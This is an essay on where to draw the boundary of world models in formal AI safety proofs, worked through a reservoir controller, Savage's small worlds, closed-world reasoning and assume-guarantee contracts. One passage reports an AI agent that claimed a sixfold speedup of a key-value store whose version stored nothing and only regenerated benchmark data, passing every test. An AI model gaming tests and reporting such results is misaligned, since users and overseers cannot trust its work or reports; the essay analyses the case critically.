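# Where to draw the boundary of a world model used in a safety proof

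## What does a safety proof say about the world, and what can it leave out?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers intend. Chip makers use it routinely to find design errors, and researchers have verified whole operating-system kernels. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case that a mathematical model allows, including infinitely many that nobody will ever try. The guarantee is limited to that model. As Paulson (2025) notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, to prove a theorem about the real world is to prove it about a mathematical model of the real world.

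Every model has to leave things out. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, notes that traffic models typically ignore the temperaments of taxi drivers, and argues that without such omissions nobody could think or compute at all. Some omissions are harmless, but others invalidate a safety guarantee, and it is hard to tell which kind an omission is before something goes wrong. This problem now matters for AI because a number of researchers want to base the safety of powerful AI systems on proofs.

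### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) brought several such proposals together under one name. Its framework has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement, written in the world model's variables, of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Without a world model, one can still prove things about inputs and outputs, such as that a gate opens when a sensor reads 95. Proving that the dam behind the gate does not overflow also requires a description of how the water behaves.

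The formal version takes a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations $O$. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over a set $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for the subsets of $X$. A world model is then a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

The world model takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state comes next. Each distribution describes chance that we can put numbers on, while the set, called a credal set, represents ignorance that we can't quantify. If the set has a single member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If every member puts all its weight on one outcome, the model only lists what can happen, without probabilities. Computer scientists call this a *nondeterministic model*, and a proof about it has to cover every outcome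 on the list.

A policy $\pi$ turns the history of observations and actions into a distribution over next actions. The specification $\psi$ assigns each policy $\pi$ and world model $m$ a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system has a guarantee if the result falls in a range that somebody has declared permissible.

This definition refers only to $m$, not to the world itself. Smith complained decades earlier that program verification has the same gap, because a proof relates a program to a specification, both written in terms of a model, and no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues address that relation in the last of three criteria attached to their plain-language definition. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, the verifier should deliver a quantitative guarantee,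 and the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification", overapproximating them conservatively where feasible. But they also remark that the world model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate.

Those two remarks are consistent only if someone can recognise what is relevant without modelling it first, and the framework has no test for that. Its practical advice is to keep the model open to audit and to monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong. People also dispute whether adequate models of open-ended settings are feasible, partly because of chaotic dynamics, but the boundary problem arises even for a model that everyone agrees is feasible. It also becomes more pressing as proofs become easier to produce.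 In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme along these lines, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme would like to model water operations, among other systems, and a very small water operation is enough to show the problem.

### A verified reservoir

A reservoir has a level $x$, where 0 is empty and 100 is the top of the dam. Each hour an inflow $w$ between 0 and 2 arrives. A gate can release up to 3 per hour. An automatic controller reads the level at the start of the hour and sets the release $u$: it releases 3 when $x$ is at least 95, and otherwise 1 (or $x$, if less than 1 is left). The next level is

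$$x' = x + w - u.$$

The specification is that the level stays between 0 and 100. The proof covers one hour at a time, starting from the assumption that the level is now within those limits.

- If $x \ge 95$, the release is 3, so $x' = x + w - 3$ lies between 92 and 99.
- If $1 \le x < 95$, the release is 1, so $x'$ lies between $x - 1$, which is at least 0, and $x + 1$, which is below 96.
- If $x < 1$, the release is $x$, so $x' = w$, which lies between 0 and 2.

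In every case the next level is within the limits too, and by induction it stays there forever.

This example fits the formal definition. The states are the levels, and they must include levels above 100, because otherwise the model could not represent an overflow and the specification would hold trivially. The world model is nondeterministic because it returns one outcome for each inflow between 0 and 2, without probabilities. The theorem is also rather good, since it requires no estimate of rainfall and holds for droughts, storms, and an enemy who picks the worst inflow every hour.

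The *boundary* of this model is the line between what it represents and what it leaves out. The model represents the level, the inflow and the release. It leaves out everything else, including the state of the gate, the accuracy of the sensor and the valley downstream.

### Debris and a campsite

If debris collects at the gate and limits its release to 1.5 per hour, an inflow of 2 raises the level by 0.5 an hour. Starting from 95, the level reaches 100 after ten hours and overflows in the eleventh. No controller could prevent this while the inflow stays at 2, because the gate can't release that much. The proof contains no mathematical error. It shows that the level stays within the limits if the gate can release 3 per hour, and that premise is now false. The debris is an *omitted cause*, a variable outside the model that influences variables inside it and so can make the proof's premises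 false.

Smith's own example has the same structure. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith sees no reason to believe that a correctness proof would have revealed the problem, since the program behaved correctly according to a model that did not include the moon.

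In the second case the gate works correctly. The level reaches 95, the controller releases 3, and the water floods a campsite downstream. The premises are all true, and so is the conclusion, since the level never leaves its limits, but the guarantee is incomplete. The flood is an *omitted effect*, something the system influences but the specification cannot mention because it is outside the model.

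The flood may have been avoidable. Suppose the river stays within its banks at a release of 2.5. The same proof works for a controller that releases 2.5 instead of 3, because the level still falls by at least 0.5 an hour from 95 upwards. Both controllers meet the specification equally well. An engineer could add the requirement $u \le 2.5$, because the release is in the model, but only an engineer who already knew about the campsite would think of it. Smith makes a similar point about buying a refrigerator by contract. The buyer specifies temperature, power, volume and cost, but does not think to add that the refrigerator must not fling projectiles when someone opens the door.

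The framework's third criterion requires the model to cover effects relevant to the specification. A model without debris violates it, because debris bears on whether the level stays below 100. But a model without the campsite arguably meets the criterion as worded, since the specification concerns only the level. Any requirement to include the campsite must then come from the first criterion, that the specification encode what society counts as acceptable risk. But people can write into a specification only what the model has variables for, so the choice of boundary has already limited what their deliberation can produce.

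Software engineers face the same two problems. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "model gap", between the modelled environment and the real one, from a "requirement gap", between the written requirements and what people want. In one case, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent reported about six times the throughput, and its version passed every correctness test. But that version stored nothing and regenerated the benchmark's predictable data on demand. The test environment lacked the unpredictable data of real use, and the written requirements did not say that a store must keep the data its clients put in it. Krentsel and colleagues point out that narrowing one gap need not narrow the other. In the reservoir example, adding debris to the model would still leave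 the campsite out of the requirements.

The key-value store also suggests why omissions are more dangerous when a capable optimiser is involved. A human engineer would probably have used common sense to reject a store that stores nothing, even though no document ruled it out. A search process that tries many candidates against a fixed model and specification tends to exploit their omissions when doing so gives a candidate an advantage.

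Perhaps the system could discover what its model lacks by interacting with the world. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a method that learns explicit rules from interaction, proves theorems about them in the proof checker Lean, and tests the rules against further experience, so that a discrepancy points to a particular assumption. The demonstrations use puzzle-like environments with immediate, observable feedback, and the paper leaves richer hidden state for later work. The debris is hidden state that doesn't affect releases in ordinary operation, because the controller never releases more than 1 below 95, and a gate that can pass 1.5 does that just as well as a clean one. Years of records from ordinary operation would fit the model perfectly, and no evidence against it would appear until the flood.

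### Three ways to treat an outside variable

Once someone has thought of the debris, they can deal with it in three ways. Let $c$ be the most the gate can pass in an hour.

The simplest option is to hold $c$ constant. The original model did this with $c = 3$, though $c$ was never a variable in it and the modelers may not have noticed they were making a choice. By default, the proof also goes through as if most variables that nobody thought of had one fixed, harmless value. Machine-learned world models can make such assumptions harder to find. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that operational assumptions and uncertainty bounds often remain outside the model.

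Another option is to give $c$ a probability distribution. Suppose records show that debris cuts the gate's capacity to 1.5 in one hour out of a hundred. If the hours are independent, the chance that this happens in every hour of a given eleven-hour stretch is $10^{-22}$, which is negligible. But debris tends to stay until a crew removes it, and if blockages are rare and last for weeks, the chance is close to one in a hundred. Both models match the recorded frequency, yet their results differ by twenty orders of magnitude. A distribution is more informative than a constant, but using one requires knowing how the outside variable behaves over time, and engineers usually don't know this about a variable they have only just thought of.

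The last option is to let $c$ vary freely from hour to hour between some floor $L$ and 3, as the model already lets the inflow vary within limits. The gate passes as much of the controller's request as $c$ allows. When the level $x$ is above 95, the next level is then at most $x + 2 - L$. If $L$ is at least 2, the level can't rise from there, and the old proof still works with one line changed. If $L$ is below 2, the proof fails because the level can keep rising during a long run of high inflow. The proof doesn't depend on how often debris comes or how long it stays. It only requires that the gate can always pass at least 2, a claim an engineer can inspect and defend.

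A model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more, is an *overapproximation*. For example, the reservoir model allows inflow to stay at 2 for eleven hours, though real inflow may never do so. The extra behaviours don't make the proof unsound, because if everything the model allows is safe, so is everything the real system can do. But they can produce spurious bug reports, about failures that can't happen in the real system. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) note that overapproximation works well for traditional targets such as device drivers, which meet their environment at a well-defined interface. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they expect so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. They also doubt that anyone could define all the variables such a model would need. This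 second problem is more fundamental, since one cannot set limits on a variable without naming it or at least naming the place where its influence enters.

### What a criterion for safe omission would have to deliver

Let $v$ stand for everything outside the boundary, and let $m^*$ be a full model that describes both $v$ and the inside state $s$. Leaving out $v$ is safe if two conditions hold. For omitted causes, the small model $m$ must allow every behaviour of $s$ that $m^*$ allows under any $v$ that can occur. The debris example violates this condition, because $m$ has no behaviour in which the level rises from 95 while the controller requests full release. For omitted effects, every course of events that meets the written specification must also be acceptable once $v$ is taken into account, which is not true in the campsite example.

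The two conditions can sometimes be met. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the only requirement is that the output equal the sum modulo 256 under fixed Boolean rules. A model can represent all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the requirement is exact, so neither gap remains for that property. Covering timing, power consumption, heat or faults would require extending the model and the requirements, and each extension could have gaps of its own.

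Nobody has the full model $m^*$ of a reservoir, or of an AI system at work in a city. If we had it, we could run the proof in it and would not need to choose a boundary. A useful criterion therefore has to establish the two conditions from more limited information, such as a bound on how strongly the outside can affect what is modelled or on how far the system's outputs can reach. That information has to come from outside $m$. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reasoning within a model cannot show that the model omits nothing important, and that adding detail only moves the boundary. We should therefore ask how much knowledge of the outside each candidate criterion requires, and how anyone could obtain it.

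The world model also has to be narrow enough that some controller can be proved safe. An engineer who knows nothing about the gate could let $c$ range from 0 to 3, which covers every possible blockage. But that range includes a fully shut gate, and every controller fails if the gate is shut while water is still coming in. The analysis then can't help the dam's owner choose which controller to install.

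## When does a small-world decision agree with the full picture?

A version of the boundary problem also arises in decision theory. Someone choosing under uncertainty has to list the possibilities that bear on the choice, and any list short enough to write down leaves some out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage built the standard theory of such choices and also asked when a short list is good enough.

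### Savage's omelet

In Savage's theory, a *state* is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person choosing, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If someone's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, they choose as if they assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

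In Savage's example, you are making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If you also aren't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage splits each of the two states (good and rotten) according to the answer, which makes four states.

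*Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler, 2012) describes how the statistician Glenn Shafer later enlarged the example in a less obvious way. Suppose a guest can tell eggs less than 36 hours old from older ones. An omelet made only of fresh eggs is then a better dish, a "Nero Wolfe omelet". If all the good eggs are equally fresh, the possibilities are as follows.

| Act | Sixth egg good, eggs fresh | Sixth egg good, eggs stale | Sixth egg rotten, others fresh | Sixth egg rotten, others stale |
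|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg Nero Wolfe omelet | Six-egg ordinary omelet | No omelet, five eggs lost | No omelet, five eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg Nero Wolfe omelet, saucer to wash | Six-egg ordinary omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg Nero Wolfe omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg ordinary omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg Nero Wolfe omelet, one egg lost | Five-egg ordinary omelet, one egg lost | Five-egg Nero Wolfe omelet | Five-egg ordinary omelet |

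Enlarging the problem turns "six-egg omelet" from a sure consequence into a gamble on freshness. Savage generalizes this by comparing a *small world*, a simplified description of a decision, with the *grand world*, an ideal description that leaves out nothing relevant. Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and each small-world consequence is a grand-world act, whose result depends on details the small world omits.

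On this definition, a small world neglects distinctions between states. Savage distinguishes that from ignoring some states outright, which he thinks may be useful when a person regards those states as virtually impossible. The reservoir model from the previous section did both. It treated a level of 95 with campers downstream and a level of 95 without them as one state. It also had no states in which the gate was blocked, although nobody had judged debris virtually impossible.

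### Two proverbs and a missing criterion

Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, which suggests using the largest, the entire history of the universe. But he found that idea vague and doubted that anyone could make it precise without losing its universality.

Savage described the practical difficulty as a conflict between two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to foresee every contingency and choose one policy for the rest of their life. Savage called this preposterous, since we can't even plan a picnic that way. People instead confine their attention to a problem small enough that they can look before they leap within it. Savage wrote, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He suspected that the choice was a matter of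 judgment and experience for which no complete general principles exist, and he took some comfort in knowing that people have a lot of practice at it and mostly agree. This is less reassuring for a new kind of AI system, because nobody has much practice with it.

### Real and pseudo-microcosms

Later in the book, Savage offered a test of whether a small world is adequate, but not a way to find an adequate one. He said he discussed the grand world "tongue in cheek" because he had no better method.

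A small world is a real microcosm if it satisfies the seven postulates, its probability for every event equals the grand world's probability for that event, and its utility for every consequence equals the expected utility of that consequence in the grand world. If it satisfies the postulates but this agreement isn't assured, Savage called it a pseudo-microcosm. He proved that the utilities always agree, which he found somewhat surprising, but the probabilities can differ.

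Suppose that Jones, the man choosing between cars in Savage's book, can win a convertible by betting on the summer's weather. Dry and wet summers are equally likely. The car is worth 3 to Jones in a dry summer, when a driving holiday will go ahead, and 1 in a wet one. The small world contains the weather and the car but not the holiday. A bet on a dry summer is then worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ to Jones, and a bet on a wet one only 0.5. An observer who thinks the car is always worth 2, its average value, and sees Jones value the bet on a dry summer at 1.5 will infer that Jones gives a dry summer a probability of 0.75, and will see no inconsistency in the betting.

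In general, let $P$ be the grand world's probability, and let $h$ and $g$ be two small-world consequences, such as winning the car and winning nothing. The probability implied by betting behaviour is

$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h - g \mid B)}{E(h - g)}.$$

For a dry summer this is $0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$. The two probabilities agree if

$$E(h - g \mid B) = E(h - g)$$

for every event $B$ that has a positive probability. In words, learning which small-world event has occurred must not change how much better one consequence is than another.

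The 0.75 and the average value of 2 both come from Jones's own preferences, and together they rank Jones's bets correctly. The error appears when the numbers come from different sources. Suppose an adviser takes 0.5 from the weather records and 2 from Jones's average valuation. Both inputs are correct, but the adviser will value the bet at 1 and wrongly tell Jones to accept a sure prize worth 1.2 instead.

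Like the adviser, safety engineers often have to combine a failure rate from one study with an estimate of harm from another. Suppose flooding the campsite causes 3 units of harm in summer and 1 in winter, and all the storms that force a full release come in summer. Then an analyst who uses the average harm of 2 understates the harm of every flood by a third, even if the storm statistics are exactly right.

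Savage pointed out that we could check whether the condition holds if we had two materially different consequences whose values were the same in every grand-world state. But he thought that a sure consequence is an idealization that perhaps nothing approximates well. He was most confident that the condition holds for lotteries. The numbers drawn affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so the value of a prize can't depend on them. The inflow to a reservoir is different, because the storms that raise it may also bring debris, keep campers away and fill neighbouring streams.

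Savage conceded that his condition seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the danger of being fooled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but called the lack of a usable criterion grounds for caution. Drechsler reports that Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and objected that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities agree with grand-world ones. Drechsler adds that if the grand world is itself a model, it must abstract from something too. Savage may not have disagreed, since he wrote in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that an ultimate analysis of consequences might seem desirable but probably doesn't exist (quoted in Modica 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*).

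Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, proposed a more modest reading, in which people construct small worlds and an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be good. I think this is the right way to see Savage's lottery example, where the analogy is perfect because the decision is a game of chance. For a reservoir, somebody has to argue from facts about rivers and campers that the omitted variables are as irrelevant as the numbers on the drum.

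### When the outside separates from the inside

One can look for conditions under which the best choice in the small world stays best in the grand world, rather than compare the two worlds' probabilities. Bordley and Hazen (1992) pointed out in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* that Savage's postulates alone don't guarantee this agreement between choices. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) give two conditions that together guarantee it for someone who maximises expected utility.

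Let $s$ be the state of the modelled part of the world and $a$ the choice under analysis. Let $v$ be the state of everything outside the model, and $b$ the choices that the decision-maker hasn't considered. *Separable utility* requires that total utility have the form

$$U = u_{\text{in}}(s,a) + u_{\text{out}}(v,b) + k\,u_{\text{in}}(s,a)\,u_{\text{out}}(v,b),$$

where $k$ is a constant and both $1 + k u_{\text{in}}$ and $1 + k u_{\text{out}}$ are always positive. *Independent beliefs* requires that $s$ and $v$ be statistically independent.

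If $k = 0$, utility is additive, so expected utility is the expected value of $u_{\text{in}}$ plus the expected value of $u_{\text{out}}$, even if $s$ and $v$ are correlated. The choice $a$ affects only the inside term, so the best $a$ is the same whatever happens outside. When utility is additive, the small-world decision therefore needs only the separability condition to agree with the full picture.

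If $k$ isn't zero, the formula can be rewritten as

$$1 + kU = (1 + k u_{\text{in}})(1 + k u_{\text{out}}).$$

With independent beliefs, the expectation of this product is the product of the two expectations. The outside factor is positive, so it scales the inside factor without changing which $a$ is best. Without independence this step fails. For example, a homeowner whose aversion to risking a given sum doesn't depend on their wealth fits the formula with $k = -1$. If they are deciding whether to insure against a hurricane that would also close their workplace, a model that leaves out their job will undervalue the insurance.

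Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", but for a safety proof the bigger problem is that the notation already assumes there are no omitted effects or omitted causes. The outside term $u_{\text{out}}(v,b)$ doesn't contain $a$, so the choice under analysis has no effect on anything outside the model. This excludes the campsite, which floods because of the release the controller chooses. Likewise, $u_{\text{in}}(s,a)$ doesn't contain $v$, which excludes debris that limits what the gate can pass. A safety proof needs somebody to establish that no such effects or causes have been omitted.

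Even when the modeled and omitted parts of the world don't influence each other, safety limits tend to break separability, because many of them are thresholds. Suppose the river below the dam floods when its flow exceeds 2.5, and a side stream that the model omits adds either 0 or 1. Releasing 1 is always harmless, but releasing 2 is harmless only when the stream adds 0, and otherwise causes a flood. Under the formula, the extra harm from releasing 2 instead of 1 could vary in size with the stream's flow, but it couldn't be zero in one case and positive in the other. So the conditions fail even though the stream doesn't affect the dam or its reservoir, or the other way around.

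### Keeping to small worlds

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, responds by taking Savage's restriction literally. He argues that Bayesian decision theory, which means maximising expected utility and updating probabilities by Bayes' rule, belongs only in small worlds. On Binmore's reading of Savage, a person should imagine every course that events could take, ask what they would believe after each, and adjust those beliefs until they are consistent. Updating by Bayes' rule then just gives the beliefs they have already settled on. In a large world nobody can complete this process, and an event may occur whose implications the person never examined. Binmore thinks it would be foolish not to reconsider then, even if that means departing from Bayes' rule.

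This is good advice about when to trust a calculation, but it doesn't show where to draw the boundary. The reservoir's engineers could have considered every inflow between 0 and 2 and concluded that their world was small.

The philosopher Daniel Greco replies to this criticism that every theory of choice faces the same problem, since people can apply any of them only to a simplified description of their situation. The reservoir example supports this, as its model failed because of debris even though it used no probabilities. If the problem is universal, that is a reason not to single out Bayesians, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular small world.

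Some decision rules are more sensitive than others to enlarging the small world. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability $p$ of doing at least that well, such as $p^2$, instead of by $p$ itself. Suppose a person who uses $p^2$ must choose between a sure utility of 3 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 on a fair coin flip. The gamble scores $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$, so they take the sure 3. Suppose the enlarged world also includes an independent fair coin that adds 0 or 20 to their utility whichever option they choose. The sure option then scores $3 + 0.25 \times 20 = 8$ and the gamble scores $(0.75^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25^2) \times 10 = 8.75$, so the same person takes the gamble.

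- The sure option becomes an even chance of 3 or 23, which scores $3 + 0.25 \times 20 = 8$.
- The flip becomes an equal chance of 0, 10, 20 or 30, which scores $10 \times (0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) = 8.75$.

The same person now prefers the gamble. The added coin is independent and its value adds to the payoff, so Grant and Quiggin's conditions hold, and expected utility favours the gamble both before (5 to 3) and after (15 to 13). A rule that looks only at the worst case also gives the same result both times, 3 against 0. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg found a similar reversal in their 2017 paper, *Risk Writ Large*. Buchak's theory gets much of its appeal from the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people favour certainty in a way that expected utility can't explain. Thoma and Weisberg showed that on one natural grand-world description of those choices, Buchak's model is risk-seeking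 rather than risk-averse. An analyst who builds risk aversion into a safety criterion can therefore get a different answer after adding a variable that has nothing to do with the system.

### Valuations that survive enlargement

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who returned to the egg example in *Savage's Omelet* (1977), had developed a theory in which enlargement does less damage. In place of separate states and consequences, Jeffrey attaches both probabilities and values to propositions. "The car in a dry summer" and "the car in a wet summer" are different propositions, so they can have different values without distorting anyone's probabilities. The value of any proposition $X$ is the average of its values with and without a further proposition $Y$:

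$$V(X) = P(Y \mid X)\,V(X \wedge Y) + P(\neg Y \mid X)\,V(X \wedge \neg Y).$$

Splitting $X$ more finely does not change its value, provided the finer values average out to it. Suppose the dam's owner values a full release at 0 and then learns of the campsite. If campers are there one time in ten, and a release is worth $-50$ when it floods them and 0 otherwise, the average is $-5$. The owner's original value of 0 was wrong, and Jeffrey's theory could not have revealed the error beforehand. A valuation stays the same in a larger model if it already took details like the campers into account, at least implicitly.

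Economists have also studied how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose an operator gives low inflow a probability of 0.75 and high inflow 0.25, then realises that the gate could be blocked, and gives that 0.2. Low and high inflow with a clear gate drop to 0.6 and 0.2, which keeps their ratio at three to one. Franz Dietrich extended Savage's theorem to changes of awareness in both states and outcomes, and derived a similar proportional rule for events that the change leaves unaffected. But high inflow may well bring the debris that blocks the gate, in which case the ratio should change. The rule also doesn't determine the probability of a blocked gate, so the operator has to get that from somewhere else.

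In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), Binmore avoids needing that number by using ranges. After a surprise, the old events keep their probabilities, which limit those of the new events. High inflow with a blocked gate is part of high inflow, so its probability is at most 0.25. It is at least 0, because no event in the old model guarantees it. This range reflects how little the operator knows, and a cautious operator could plan for the upper figure. Credal sets generalise the idea. But the method applies only once somebody has thought of debris, and people rely on a safety proof before then.

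Modica's model does apply earlier, because it describes someone who suspects that their model omits something. This person prefers having a good outcome to choosing an act that appears to produce it in every state, and the more they trust the model, the weaker this preference is. Using a verified controller is such an act, since it appears to keep the water level within limits whatever the inflow, so the dam's owner could reasonably discount it. But the size of the discount depends on the owner's confidence in the model, and the owner would need evidence about the gate, the river and the valley to know whether that confidence was justified.

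## What does a proof assume about everything it does not mention?

The first reservoir model had no variable for the gate's capacity, yet its proof held only for a gate that could release 3 an hour. Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, because databases rarely list what is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) described a common way to fill the gaps, the *closed-world assumption*, under which any statement that the database neither contains nor implies counts as false.

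### When absence counts as a no

The closed-world assumption is harmless in an airline's database. If there is no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, a traveller can conclude that the flight doesn't go there. The assumption also saves people from entering negative facts, which in most domains far outnumber the positive ones. In another of Reiter's examples, a database has four entries showing which of four teachers teach which of three students. Under the assumption, the two teachers with no entry for student B don't teach B. Ordinary logic can't draw that conclusion from the four entries alone, so someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well.

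Formally, the rule adds "not $F$" to the database for every basic fact $F$ that doesn't follow from it. This can cause a contradiction. Suppose the dam's inspection log has one entry, that either the gate or the debris screen in front of it is damaged. Neither "the gate is damaged" nor "the screen is damaged" follows from this entry, so the rule adds that both are undamaged, which contradicts the entry. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that the dam is safe.

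Reiter showed that the rule can't produce a contradiction in a consistent *Horn* database, where each entry asserts at most one positive fact, possibly under conditions. "If ice forms, the screen is damaged" is allowed, but "the gate or the screen is damaged" is not. Avoiding contradiction isn't enough for safety, though, because an empty log is also a Horn database, and under the rule it implies that nothing at the dam is damaged. Reiter noted that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain". An airline has total knowledge of its flights because it decides which ones exist, but no one has that control over what may drift into a dam's gate.

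### Circumscription

McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), approached the problem from common-sense reasoning. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and somebody can always add to this list. McCarthy's main example is the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream has missed the point of the puzzle, but nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge or a leak in the boat.

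McCarthy's solution, *circumscription*, assumes that a property applies to as few things as the known facts allow. Let $T(P)$ be the known facts about a property $P$, and let $T(\Phi)$ be the same facts with another property $\Phi$ in its place. Circumscription adds, for every $\Phi$,

$$\bigl[\,T(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \to P(x))\,\bigr] \to \forall x\,(P(x) \to \Phi(x)).$$

In words, if everything with property $\Phi$ also has property $P$, and $\Phi$ would satisfy the known facts just as well, then only things with $\Phi$ have $P$. In the inspection log, $P$ is "damaged". If the gate is damaged, then "being the gate" satisfies the log's only entry, so nothing except the gate is damaged. The same reasoning works for the screen. Circumscription therefore implies that exactly one of the two is damaged, and the contradiction disappears.

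But this conclusion is not cautious enough for a safety engineer. The log is consistent with damage to both the screen and the gate, and a storm that breaks the screen may well break the gate too.

Circumscription can also express the reservoir's unstated premise. Suppose the gate releases what the controller requests unless something prevents it. If the known facts don't imply that anything prevents the release, circumscription lets us conclude that nothing does. McCarthy regarded such a conclusion as a conjecture that the known facts include all the relevant ones. Convention makes the conjecture safe in a puzzle, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". McCarthy also rejected calling a bridge improbable, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they usually have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

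### What one new fact can overturn

Mathematical proof is *monotonic*, which means that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, and it remains so when premises are added. Closed-world reasoning and circumscription are not monotonic, because they draw conclusions from the absence of a fact, and someone may later discover that fact. *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (McCarthy, 2001) describes a plan to fly from Glasgow to Moscow. We can conclude by circumscription that the traveller will arrive, but not if we add that the traveller has lost the ticket, even though every earlier fact is unchanged.

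The safety argument for the reservoir combines both kinds of reasoning. The theorem's conclusion about the level follows from premises about the inflow and the gate, and no discovery can invalidate that inference. If an engineer adds "the gate can release only 1.5" while keeping the premise that it can release 3, the conclusion still follows, but so does every other statement, because the premises now contradict each other. The argument also needs an earlier step, from "we know of nothing that limits the gate" to "the gate can release 3". This step is the closure of the model. A proof checker can confirm the theorem but cannot check the closure, which the debris overturns.

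### Assume-guarantee contracts

Companies that build cars or aircraft from suppliers' parts have a practical reason to write such closures down. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) note in *Contracts for System Design* that designers often rely on hidden assumptions about other parts of a system, so nobody can compare those assumptions with how the parts behave. An assume-guarantee *contract* makes the assumptions explicit by stating what a component assumes of its environment and what it guarantees in return.

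*Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) defines this with sets. A behaviour is any sequence of values that a fixed list of variables might take over time. The assumption $A$, the guarantee $G$, the environment $E$ and the component $M$ are all sets of behaviours, where $E$ and $M$ consist of the behaviours that the environment and the component allow.

- The environment satisfies the contract if $E \subseteq A$.
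- The component satisfies the contract if $A \cap M \subseteq G$.

The component therefore has no obligations once the environment breaks the assumption.

The reservoir controller's contract could assume that the level starts between 0 and 100, that the sensor reports the true level, that the inflow each hour is between 0 and 2, and that the gate releases whatever the controller requests, up to 3. Under these assumptions, it would guarantee that the level stays between 0 and 100.

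A contract $(A', G')$ *refines* another contract $(A, G)$ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, that is, if $A' \supseteq A$ and $G' \subseteq G$. (Benveniste and colleagues first add to each guarantee all behaviours outside the contract's assumption. This doesn't change the contract's meaning, because the component has no obligations there.) A component that satisfies $(A', G')$ can replace one built to $(A, G)$ without anyone rechecking the rest of the system.

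For example, the controller that spares the campsite by requesting 2.5 instead of 3 only needs to assume that the gate can pass 2. Its contract can also guarantee that the release never exceeds 2.5, so this contract refines the first one.

A contract is also worthless if no environment could satisfy its assumption, because $A$ is then empty and every component satisfies the contract. Benveniste and colleagues therefore call a contract *compatible* only if at least one environment satisfies its assumption. This requirement excludes impossible assumptions but not unrealistic ones. For example, if a contract assumed an inflow of exactly 1 every hour, a gate stuck at a release of 1 would satisfy the contract.

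### Joining two dams

When two components work together, their *composition* guarantees both $G_1$ and $G_2$. Its assumption is the weakest one that, combined with each component's guarantee, ensures the other's assumption:

$$A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2).$$

Suppose a second dam upstream is guaranteed to release between 0 and 1.5 an hour, and a tributary that adds at most 0.5 joins the river between the two dams. The inflow to the lower reservoir is then at most 2, as its controller assumes. If the upstream release could be guaranteed only to stay at or below 1.8, the inflow might reach 2.3, and the check, which can be done before anything is built, would fail.

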